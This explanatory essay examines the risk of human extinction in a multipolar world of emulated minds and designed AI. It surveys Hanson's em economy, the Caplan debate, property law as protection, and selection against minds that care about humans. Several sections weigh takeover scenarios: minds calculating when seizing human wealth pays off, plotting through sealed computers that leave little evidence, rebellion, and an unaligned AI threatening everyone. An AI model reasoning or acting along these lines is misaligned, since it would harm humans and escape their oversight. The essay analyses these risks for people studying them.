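# The Risk of Human Extinction in a World of Many Emulated or Artificial Minds, and How to Estimate It per Unit of Time

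## What is a world of many artificial minds, and what would count as human extinction in it?

A world of many artificial minds is a possible future where copied human minds, advanced AI systems or a mix of both do most of the work and hold most of the power, but no single one rules the rest. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued for nearly two decades about whether biological humans would survive in it. Some expect humans to live on as wealthy retirees. Others expect competition, neglect or war to wipe them out, perhaps in little calendar time, because software can run much faster than brains. The two sides often have different kinds of minds in mind and mean different things by extinction, so both terms need to be defined first.

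### Emulations, singletons and multipolar worlds

The copied minds in question are whole-brain emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original when run on suitable hardware. They distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a brain's internal state x changes with inputs I according to the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if, given roughly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no copy would pass this strict test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest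 a softer test, in which the model's error must stay below the noise already present in the brain, so that the emulation does what the person might well have done.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed forecast of a world run by emulations, calls an emulation an "em". In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares an em to an old program running on a new computer through an emulator. The program works even though nobody has figured out how. This matters for human survival because engineers who can copy a mind without understanding it can't easily redesign it, so the first ems would probably want much the same things as the people they came from.

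Ems also differ from biological people in that their owners could copy them like any file and run them faster or slower by changing the hardware. A fast em might live through a subjective year, meaning a year as the em experiences it, in less than a calendar day. Designed AI systems, which engineers train or program without copying a brain, share both features and differ from ems mainly in where their motives come from.

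Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the gap with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up, because the diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. Similarly, a designed AI that talks like a kind person may or may not share that person's reasons for caring about humans.

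Human motives do not guarantee safety. Mark Bahner, a reader commenting on Econlib (2016), recalled telling Hanson that it made no sense to build machines with human prejudice, greed and laziness. By his account, Hanson insisted that an em without these traits wouldn't be an em.

The other pair of terms concerns who is in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or an uploaded human who had enhanced himself enough to take over. Bostrom also counts a single moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals,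 much as a liberal state does, so a planet crowded with artificial minds might still be one.

A multipolar world is one in which many agents or groups hold comparable power and none controls the rest. Grace (2015), in *Event*, describes it as a society that continues to contain many similarly influential agents, with no winner who takes all. Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that it is hard to separate from a multipolar world. If many minds kept a peace so secure that no member could break it, their arrangement might count as a singleton under his definition. A permanently safe multipolar world is therefore close to a contradiction in his terms, and people who hope for one may be hoping for a decentralised singleton.

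### Where the question comes from

The debate over whether AI would produce one winner or many took its familiar form in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself could very quickly overtake everyone else. Hanson expected improvements to spread through an economy of many competing and trading parties. Bostrom had argued on broader grounds in 2005 that Earth-originating intelligence would more likely than not eventually form a singleton, a single winner, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to nation states and beyond.

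He nonetheless devoted chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to the alternative. According to a reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 17*, the chapter starts by assuming that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, with light regulation and well-protected property rights. Wages then fall towards the cost of running the substitutes, which may be less than a human needs to live. All income comes from capital, so humans who own some become very rich and the rest depend on charity or redistribution. If new minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the resources run short.

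Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, held a workshop with Hanson on 26 January 2015 to find research projects on such worlds. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* came out of it, and one entry asks researchers to identify risks that are distinctive to a multipolar scenario or much more serious in one. It offers three examples:

- evolutionary dynamics lead to an outcome that nobody wanted at the start;
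- AI systems that are poorly integrated into human society cause or allow its destruction;
- AI systems have different values from humans, and most resources end up serving those values.

Other entries address the same worry indirectly. They cover whether human investors could keep their assets while faster minds lived through what amounted to millions of years of history, how AI would change violent conflict between states, and whether artificial agents could make firmer commitments than people can. For the question about investors, the workshop suggested looking at data on past expropriations. None of the projects addresses how probable human extinction would be, or how the chance would build up over time.

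### Four outcomes that go by one name

People fare quite differently in those three examples. If other values absorb most of the resources, humans might be alive, and even comfortable, but irrelevant. The "destruction" of human society might or might not leave survivors. An outcome that nobody wanted could leave humans in almost any condition.

Human extinction in the strict sense is the death of all biological humans. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over what happens, and billions of people could survive it. Humans might also survive only as emulations, with particular human minds running as software after all biological humans have died. Or a war that destroyed the power stations and chips along with the people might end every mind, including emulated and designed ones.

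These are not four separate boxes. Survival only as emulations and the death of all minds are both ways for biological humans to be extinct, and there is a further way, in which designed AI is all that remains. For any given date,

P(no biological humans) = P(ems remain, with or without designed AI) + P(only designed AI remains) + P(no minds remain).

The sum excludes disempowerment that leaves humans alive, although such disempowerment could raise the later chance of every term in the sum. An estimate of "existential risk" that includes disempowerment will therefore usually be larger than an estimate of extinction risk, even if the two forecasters agree about everything that will happen.

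Recent writing still blurs the distinction between the survival of humans and the survival of human values. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the start of a series on highly multipolar futures that its author calls very speculative, discusses how far "humanity or human values" could survive. Human values might survive in ems or well-designed AI with no humans left, or humans might survive in a world governed by someone else's values.

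As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, researchers map a brain's wiring after death, by fixing the brain chemically, slicing it and imaging the slices. Each person who became an em this way would therefore reduce the number of biological humans by one. If everyone eventually chose this, biological humans would be extinct without war or murder, and a count of living bodies would be zero, just as if everyone had been massacred. Whether anyone had died would depend on one's theory of personal identity.

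### Hanson's ratings and Caplan's objection

In June 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson's book describes it, and the age of em if it ended in human extinction within one objective year (a calendar year, whatever the ems experienced). Hanson objected that his values had no bearing on a book of forecasts, then rated the value of the entire future instead. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally, a 5 to one that reaches the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further, and a 4.9 to one that reaches the em stage and loses all biological humans a year later.

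On this scale, the death of every biological human lowers the score by 0.1, while the arrival of ems raises it by 3, thirty times as much. If p is the chance that humans die out within that year, and 5 is taken as the score if they don't, the expected score is 5 − 0.1p. Even at p = 1, this is 2.9 points above the future without AI, so someone with these ratings would prefer the em world whatever the extinction risk. The ranking is clear even though the second digit shouldn't be relied on heavily, since the 5 presumably averages over some bad endings already and Hanson gave the figures in a blog comment.

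Caplan was appalled, and in a follow-up on Econlib (2016) he accused Hanson of treating imminent human extinction as a minor downside of progress. He wrote that he had no fear of robots wiping out mankind, but that if they did, he would count it as the worst event in history, and not even infinitely many ems would make up for any of the loss. Given Caplan's values, p matters enormously, though he thinks it is tiny.

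Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, which he believes it is. That is fair, but it doesn't change the ranking. He also mocked the idea that only creatures built from atoms with eight protons (oxygen) could be conscious or have moral value. This second reply addresses the real disagreement, because Caplan thinks that ems "wouldn't really be conscious anyway", in words that a reader quoted back to him on Econlib. In an earlier Econlib review (2016), Caplan had accused Hanson of building the whole book on the assumption that "Ems are just as human as you or me". The tell-tale sign, he wrote, was how little the book covers the lives of biological humans. Hanson answered that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, and Caplan reprinted that answer in Bet On It's *The Age of Em*.

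A world of ems without biological humans is morally empty if Caplan is right about consciousness, but closer to a world whose inhabitants have changed their bodies if Hanson is right. The two could agree on every physical event and every probability and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened. They could, however, settle the probability of biological extinction without first resolving whether ems are conscious. Hanson's 4.9 does not directly apply to a world that passes to designed AI with alien motives, because Caplan asked him only about ems.

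Peter Gerdes, one of Caplan's readers, wondered whether humans could go extinct at all once ems existed. He thought making synthetic egg and sperm cells and assembling a human genome would be easier than scanning a brain, so somebody could always bring humans back. Extinction might therefore not be permanent, but revival would require surviving minds that wanted to do it, and it would not bring back the people who had died.

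### How near either version is

Hanson told Scientific American that ems need cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and working models of every kind of brain cell. None is good enough yet, and he expected all three within roughly a century. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. They report that several complete wiring maps of adult fruit fly brains now exist, and that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But no method has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires.

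Work since then has mostly continued in the same direction. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The startup Eon Systems said in March that it had connected an emulated fly brain of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. A team using the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan has simulated a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The team drew on general databases of cell types and connections rather than copying one particular mouse. Stanford plans a digital twin of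 the human brain, trained on data that scientists will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about whether it is feasible or useful.

The most pointed assessment here is a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written with the help of an AI model and relying heavily on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Most existing demonstrations keep the strengths of the connections between neurons fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot learn or form memories, so it could not serve as a worker. The critical unknown is the set of rules by which synapses change over hours and days. If those rules are slightly wrong, according to the memo, the em might drift from the original person much as people change under long-term drug use, with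 altered emotions and personality. This is a problem for anyone who expects ems to keep human motives, because those motives would depend on the part of the brain's machinery that scientists understand least.

Hardware is a further obstacle. The memo estimates that running one emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent). At its central figure of 20,000, one percent of the world's stock at the end of 2026 would run about twenty emulations, too few to form an economy. These estimates are rough, and cheaper hardware and better methods could raise that number.

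Max Schons, who worked on the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first human brain on a computer will likely come in the next few decades. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within twenty years and probably within five to ten. The author thinks that even if it arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would probably take at least about another year, because brain tissue would still have to be chemically processed and imaged under microscopes. These are the judgements of a few interested people, and Schons is fairly optimistic about his own field. But he took up emulation largely to make AI safer, and he has become less certain that it will help because AI is moving so fast.

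That means we will probably face the question about designed AI sooner than the one about ems, which changes the order of events in Hanson's scenario. He has ems come first and run the world for a year or two of calendar time before the economy changes again, perhaps through a second transition to more capable designed AI. If designed AI comes first, the minds that fill the economy will not have started out as people, and any argument for human survival that relies on ems' similarity to humans will need to be replaced. Ems might still be built later with AI help, but they would enter a world where others already controlled the laws and property.

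## Why do some expect humans to survive among emulations?

Hanson has worked on the em scenario since 1994, and its basic economics has changed little. He assumes that ems arrive while designed AI is still well short of human level, so human-like minds remain the most useful workers. Most of his predictions follow from how cheaply anyone could copy those workers.

### The em economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an em (which he then called an "upload") who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't mind whether more people like her exist, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. The copy would have to find its own job and might have to borrow money for its hardware. She agrees if its wages would repay the loan and leave enough for a life worth living. The copy can then make the same decision, and so can its copies. If m is the lowest yearly income at which she would accept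 a copy, and d is the yearly loan payment, copying continues while the wage w is above m + d. Each new lawyer lowers w, until it settles at m + d for the em lawyer with the lowest m. A few willing ems can fill every job, so the others' reluctance makes little difference. In an extract from his book on Econlib, Hanson states that this assumes enough ems agree to copy themselves and that ems haven't organised to avoid competing with each other.

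According to the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds exist, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware. Food and housing for a biological human would probably cost far more than that, so humans couldn't live on wages. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson predicts that all humans quickly retire, but that as a group they are rich and get richer fast. They own land, companies and the loans that paid for the ems' hardware. Total wealth rises while wages fall, so people who had spread their savings across these assets would gain more as owners than they lost as workers, provided the ems repaid their debts.

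Hanson bases his growth forecast partly on how fast factories can make machines. Today's economy is short of workers, who take two decades to raise, but em factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. In a Slate Star Codex review of the book, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate that a factory now needs one to three months to produce machines equal to the ones it contains. From this and the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, Hanson expects the em economy to double at least monthly. The world economy now takes about 15 years to double, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Two years of monthly doubling would multiply the em economy by 2^24, or about 17 million, so a human whose $1,000 grew at the same rate would have about $17 billion.

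On Bet On It, Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy the craziest claim in the book. He puts its chance at one in a million at most, even if ems exist, because each increase in speed runs into further shortages and regulations. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice. Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, but they make one in a million look far too low. If Caplan is right about growth, humans would get rich more slowly, and the em era would probably last longer, because Hanson estimates its length from the same comparison with past eras.

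Hanson expects the era of emulations, or ems, to last a year or two. A typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so it would live through a thousand or more subjective years in that time. Ems this fast would notice even small signal delays and would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Hanson therefore expects them to crowd into a few hot, dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while", as he told MIT IDE. He does not claim to know what happens after that.

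### Why ems might leave humans alone

Hanson bases his hope for human survival on property rather than on ems being kind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human values had already changed enormously, and that nobody should expect our descendants to keep our values just because they descend from us. In the key passage of *The Age of Em*, which he quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, he calls it "a reasonable hope" that biological people will end up as the em world's pensioners. Ems might not rob or kill humans if both depend on the same courts, banks and governments, and if many ems still have personal ties to humans.

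The 1994 essay uses a joke about short people to illustrate why one group might not kill another. Short people could rise up tonight and kill everyone tall, but they know that blond people might be next week's victims, and some of their best friends are tall. Hanson generalises this in *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias. He argues that someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about the inhabitants' opinions than about whether they keep theft and violence in check. He thinks that if robots use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves and with us, humans could live comfortably among them for a long time, whatever the robots want.

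*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay written in response to Hanson, proposes a reason the strong would keep a law that protects the weak. One powerful AI facing one human should take the human's property whenever it would gain more than it lost by stealing it. But in a large society where no agent is stronger than the rest combined, law amounts to a promise by agents who together hold most of the power to side with whoever is under attack. A would-be robber has to recruit a majority without anyone reporting the plot. If the robbery succeeds, it shows everyone how easily a majority can rob a minority, and some of the robbers will be in the next minority.

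The strength of this deterrent depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans hold a fraction h of all wealth, and ems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each em already has. This multiplies each em's wealth by 1/(1 − h). Suppose the precedent also gives each em a chance q of later losing everything in the same way. Each em's expected wealth is then (1 − q)/(1 − h) times what it was before, so the seizure raises expected wealth only if q is smaller than h. If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, a 2 percent risk of being next is enough to deter ems, even without counting the cost of the fight.

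At the start, though, h is large. Hanson accepts that humans could own most of the em world for a while. If they owned 80 percent, an em would have to expect a more than 80 percent chance of losing everything before the precedent alone deterred it. The protection is therefore weakest in the first months, when humans' share is largest, and improves as that share falls, which Hanson expects to happen slowly. Ems would also be fewest and least organised in those months, which helps protect humans. But three months is 250 subjective years for a typical em, so this period would feel long to any em tempted to take humans' wealth.

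Retired ems could be allies for humans. Hanson argues that minds grow rigid with experience, so after perhaps a subjective century of work an em can no longer compete with younger ones. It can then retire to slower hardware, which costs less to run. In Alexander's example, running at full speed costs $100 a year, so an em with $10 invested at 1 percent earns ten cents a year, enough to run at one-thousandth speed indefinitely. Like a retired human, such an em wants safe investments and a government that honours old claims. Alexander suggests that slow ems might have the kind of political influence that retired Americans have through their lobby, AARP, and that humans would benefit from it.

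Humans would also live away from the land that ems value most, and supporting them would take a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson argues that modest savings now could keep many of our descendants alive if future property rights are secure, however rich everyone else becomes.

Hanson means this only as a hope. When Caplan objected that a small risk in each em generation would add up quickly in calendar time, Hanson answered that he could offer few guarantees, and that "a reasonable hope" was quite different from "don't worry".

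### Would the law still protect slow owners?

Two parts of this case conflict. In 1994 Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart and have separate cultures. He concluded that letting ems live and work among ordinary people was the best way to keep the peace, and he warned against banishing them to places such as space or the seas. But in his book, ems separate themselves by living in a few cities, running at a thousand times human speed and meeting mostly in virtual reality, while humans live elsewhere. This separation makes humans less of a nuisance to ems, but it also removes much of the mixing that was supposed to make attacking humans unthinkable.

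Personal ties would also weaken. An em that left its family at the start of January would have lived more than 80 years without them by February. Slower ems could keep in touch for longer, and owners could restart old backups that still remembered human friends, but someone would have to pay for that.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives another reason to worry about separation. A plot against a minority is easier if everyone can already see where the law might stop applying, because the plotters can then expect others to join without being asked. Robbing a clearly marked group also sets a weaker precedent, since it looks like a special case. The essay concludes that humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and robot-human mixtures, and that separate legal systems for humans and robots would be terrible. In Hanson's world, the line between humans and ems is about as clear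 as a social line can be. In the calculation above, q may be close to zero for a robbery that everyone understands to be limited to biological humans. A retired em is safer because every working em in its clan (the copies of one original person) expects to retire too.

Recruiting a majority might also be easier than it sounds, because Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans. These clans might keep a secret better than trillions of separate ems could, since they know each other very well and their members trust each other more than we trust our families. Hanson also describes a "safe", a sealed computer in which short-lived copies of two ems can talk freely and which outputs only a single yes or no. He suggests it as a way for one em to convince another without revealing what it knows, but conspirators could also use it to sound each other out while leaving very little evidence.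 The same technology would help to catch plotters, because police copies could search private files and report only the crimes they found. I don't see how anyone could tell in advance which side would gain more.

Humans might have little say in making the law. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. Under speed weighting, with a trillion ems at 1,000 times human speed, eight billion humans would have about one vote in 125,000. A retired em at one-thousandth of human speed would have a millionth of a working em's vote, so the comparison with AARP fails under this rule. Humans might make up for some of this by buying votes, since they would have plenty to spend and Hanson suggests that ems might allow votes to be sold.

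Even a fair law might be hard for humans to use, because they are so much slower than ems. If a human took two weeks to answer a legal notice, 38 years would pass for the ems running the court, so humans would have to let ems manage their affairs. Hanson told AI Impacts that economists who study the relation between owners and agents do not find that it gets worse when the agent is smarter. He may be right about intelligence, but no shareholder has yet employed a manager who could live through two whole careers between quarterly reports. The ordinary remedies, such as audits and dismissal, would also depend on ems. Living far from the ems' city would not protect humans' property, because the factories and account books are in the city, so ems could take everything humans own without going near them.

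Hanson prefers even an imperfect system of this kind to trying to control what later minds want. In *Chalmers Reply #2* on Overcoming Bias, he says that enforcing contracts between generations is easier and safer than proving that machines will always have benign values, and that it has many successful precedents. A reader objected that property is only a social convention, but so are most of the things that keep people from robbing each other now. The more serious problem is that the precedents come from societies where the old and the young were the same kind of creature and lived at the same speed.

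### People who own nothing

Hanson claims that humans as a group would be rich, but someone with only their labour to sell would have no income. In 1994 he advised people to diversify, or at least save more, and to look for ways to sell a share of their future wages in advance. He told MIT IDE that everyone should have assets or insurance before ems arrive, because the change could happen within five years once it began.

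Many people can't save, so the outcome would depend on transfers. Hanson would rather have politicians tax ems and compensate the losers than ban copying, though he admits that political systems often fail to find such deals. He also notes that, counted per em, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

Growth would make it very cheap to support people without property, but only after a delay. If supporting them all cost a tenth of world output at the start, it would cost about a hundredth of one percent after output had doubled monthly for ten months, and a single rich donor might cover it. The danger is greatest before then, when wages have collapsed but the economy has not yet grown enough to make support cheap. Governments that did nothing in those months could let a great many people die. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but it would not be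 extinction as long as some owners kept their property.

### Docile, enslaved or free

All this assumes that ems are people with property of their own, which Caplan doubts. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports Caplan's view that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either, and that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Self-interest would lead them to pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, and to keep them as slaves. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes his conclusion that humans would hold 100 percent of the wealth. Caplan thinks pitying humans in this position makes no more sense than pitying General Motors' main shareholders because they don't assemble the cars.

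Hanson answers that competition would select for productivity, and that the most productive people alive are nothing like robots. Threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and employers who want initiative or careful thought usually motivate people in other ways. The first scans would also destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will. He also argues that slavery would gain owners little, because a free em already works for little more than the cost of its hardware. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because if wages were four times the hardware cost, the top of Hanson's range, an owner who paid only for hardware would save three quarters of the wage bill.

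Caplan replied that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. He added that slave owners often punished people wrongly because they couldn't tell how much each could produce, but the owner of a thousand identical copies would know exactly.

To find out how much depended on this, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged the book about 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 12 real disagreements among 19 usable claims, and six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. Hanson has more evidence on productivity. Caplan offered one striking example and a general reference to the economics of slavery, which Hanson read without finding support for the claim. Caplan is more persuasive about the starting conditions, because a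 person's consent to the first scan doesn't control what an owner does with the millionth copy, and Hanson never claimed that no ems would be slaves.

Owners might not need docile volunteers. Alexander points out that anyone able to alter an em's mind could keep it permanently on the equivalent of a stimulant, or give its boss a switch to its reward centre. He regards this as worse than slavery, and it would make the talented workers Hanson expects as obedient as those Caplan expects.

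Obedient ems would keep humans safe only if they obeyed humans. Nobody could supervise a trillion workers running at a thousand times human speed, so most of the bosses would have to be ems, and they would control the switches. Caplan's world is safe if ems obey at every level, up to the humans at the top. Hanson's gives humans some protection if ems are free and have property to lose. In the worst case for humans, ems have ordinary human pride and resentment, as in Hanson's world, but the law treats them as equipment, as in Caplan's. Hanson warned about this in 1994, when he wrote that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled, and that treating ems as property might be especially unwise. Caplan thinks that humans would probably be wiped out within a year if ems were as Hanson describes them.

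Recent writers make the same case for designed AI. *The case for AI property rights* argues that an AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose by revolting, while one with wages and savings could lose them. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, though the essay accepts that some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in the Virginia Law Review, proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. It argues that without these rights each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whereas repeated small trades would give both a reason to keep the peace. This works only while humans have something to sell, and Hanson's retired humans no longer do useful work, so an AI would gain little from trading with them that it couldn't get by taking what they own.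 Their only protection is the AIs' need to trust one another, and it fails if the AIs find a way to keep that trust while excluding humans.

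## Does competition weed out minds that care about humans?

Even if most minds in a new economy started out caring about humans, they might not remain the majority. Minds that spent nothing on humans could put all their resources into growth, and after enough copying their descendants would outnumber the rest. The population's values could shift this way without a plot, a breakdown of law, any dislike of humans, or any mind changing its views.

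### How selection changes what a population wants

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes this case for designed AI. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None requires genes, so AI would meet them if customers adapted systems to different jobs, developers built new systems out of old ones, and people copied whatever worked. Web browsers already show this pattern. After Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, Microsoft based its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

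A little algebra shows when selection has an effect. Let p be the fraction of minds that spend something on humans, and suppose copies inherit this trait unchanged. If these supporters leave 1 − s copies for every copy the others leave, then in one generation p changes by

Δp = −s p(1 − p) / (1 − sp).

The change in p is zero if s = 0, meaning that supporting humans doesn't put a mind at a competitive disadvantage, or if p is 0 or 1, meaning that minds don't vary in whether they support humans. Otherwise p falls. Most replies to the selection argument amount to claims that s is tiny or that p will stay at 1.

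Hendrycks thinks s would be large. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less restricted AI should do at least as well in business, and companies that use it should beat companies that don't. He adds that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and that several generations of AI might fit into a few minutes.

He calls the winners "selfish", meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whatever they intend. An AI that merely takes someone's job can qualify, so a population of AIs could be selfish in this sense without endangering anyone's life. His historical evidence is also indirect. He points out that chess programs once followed rules that people could inspect, that later programs taught themselves, and that language models now pick up abilities their developers never expected.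 Developers did give up some control for performance, but his argument predicts that systems will lose out because they care about people, and none of these systems did.

Nick Bostrom had made a broader version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He feared that unguided evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent systems while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds hand over one mental function after another to cheaper standard modules, until nothing conscious remains. In another, they give up play and other pleasures because these bring in no income. Competition harms the uploaded minds themselves in both scenarios, and it would also push them to stop caring for biological humans, since that is another expense.

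*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), the most mathematical version, models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, grow there, and then launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so the first to arrive keeps them. Let x be the distance a seed travels, T the time between generations, and G the average number of seeds from one colony that reach the next oasis. Colonists at the leading edge end up with the strategy that maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If G were above 1, some colonists could pull ahead by accepting fewer surviving seeds in exchange for more speed. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier devote everything to speed, and on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

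This prediction about the frontier doesn't depend on what anyone wanted at the start. It does require values that vary or mutate, colonies that act independently, and enough time. For people on Earth it is less alarming than it sounds, since the frontier moves away from them. But Hanson also finds two cases in which colonists with the favoured preferences would not leave home until local growth had slowed. Those minds would grow first and fastest in our solar system, where the humans are.

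### A handicap of five percent

Suppose that minds that support humans give up a share c of their growth. While the others double n times, the supporters double only (1 − c)n times, so the ratio of supporters to others is multiplied by

2^((1 − c)n) / 2^n = 2^(−cn).

With c = 5 percent, this factor is 0.44 after 24 doublings and about 1 in 4,000 after 240. If supporters began as half of the population, they would still be 30 percent of it after 24 doublings, but only about 0.02 percent after 240. The result therefore depends heavily on how long the era lasts. Two years of monthly doubling, roughly what Hanson expects of the em economy, would leave many supporters. The handicap would have to be about 50 percent to shrink their share as much in those two years as a 5 percent handicap would in twenty.

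No population of minds could double 240 times on Earth, because that would multiply it by about 10^72 and the planet has only about 10^50 atoms. But selection can also happen without growth, when new minds replace old ones. If employers replaced their whole workforce ten times during each doubling of the economy, and supporters lost the same 5 percent in each round, they would go through 240 such losses in two years. The formula should therefore be applied to rounds of copying, not just to economic growth. Nobody knows how many rounds there would be in a calendar year.

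The example also assumes that c never changes, which I think is its weakest point. Feeding and housing a fixed number of humans costs roughly a fixed amount, so the share it takes up would halve each time the economy doubled. If that share started at 5 percent, the supporters' total loss over all future doublings would be 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, or 10 percent of a single doubling. Their ratio to everyone else would never fall below 2^(−0.1), or about 93 percent, of its starting value.

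The handicap would last if caring about humans restricted what a mind could do. A mind that supported humans might obey laws that others evaded, wait for a slow human to approve its decisions, or refuse to build where people lived. These restrictions would become a greater disadvantage as the economy grew. A mind that refused to build on inhabited land would give up more as land became more valuable, and a fast mind that waited a day for a human signature would lose years of its own time. So the argument that competition weeds out minds that care about humans is weak for minds that give humans money and much stronger for minds that let humans get in their way. Humans may need some of both, because money would do little for them if the air became unbreathable.

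### If copies were perfect

Software can be copied exactly, and programs can check each copy for errors. If all minds started as supporters and every copy was faithful, p(1 − p) would stay at zero and selection could not change the share of supporters. In 1998, a correspondent suggested that mutation among space colonists would leave some squatters behind. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that this sounded plausible, but that it wasn't clear how much mutation there would be.

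Accidental copying errors would be the least important source of variation among these minds. Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because armies, companies and private users would want different ones. In Hanson's scenario, ems would vary because employers tweak them and because even identical copies diverge once they lead different lives. Even a perfectly copied em might well care less about humans than the person it came from after working for a thousand subjective years.

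Selfish minds that started out rare would take a long time to matter. At c = 5 percent, if one mind in a thousand began without any concern for humans, such minds would equal the supporters in number after about 200 rounds of copying. Starting from one in a million would take 400 rounds, and from one in a trillion 800, so making them a billion times rarer only quadruples the wait. Still, 400 rounds could take longer than the whole era lasts, and the other minds might find and remove the selfish ones while they were rare. Good copying is probably more useful for delaying selfish minds than for stopping them permanently.

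Long journeys could have a similar effect in space. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops between nearby stars, which gives selection many generations to act. Colonists who travelled very far each time would go through only a few generations, so competition might lead them to different strategies.

### Growing first and helping later

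A mind that cared about humans could also avoid the handicap by being patient. It would invest everything, exactly as a selfish mind does, until the competition was over, and then spend the proceeds on humans. Its c would be zero until then. On this view, competition removes minds that are impatient or uninterested in resources, but does not select among minds by their plans for the distant future.

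The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its standard form in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and decide later what to do with the influence. If humans controlled 99 percent of resources and such an AI controlled 1 percent, the humans could split into 99 groups that each copied the AI's strategy, and expect to end up with 99 percent of the influence.

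Christiano treats this as a starting point and lists ways it could fail. Humans would need AIs that were really on their side and as capable as the others, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. An AI could also threaten to kill everyone, and humans might have no equivalent threat to make against software with backups.

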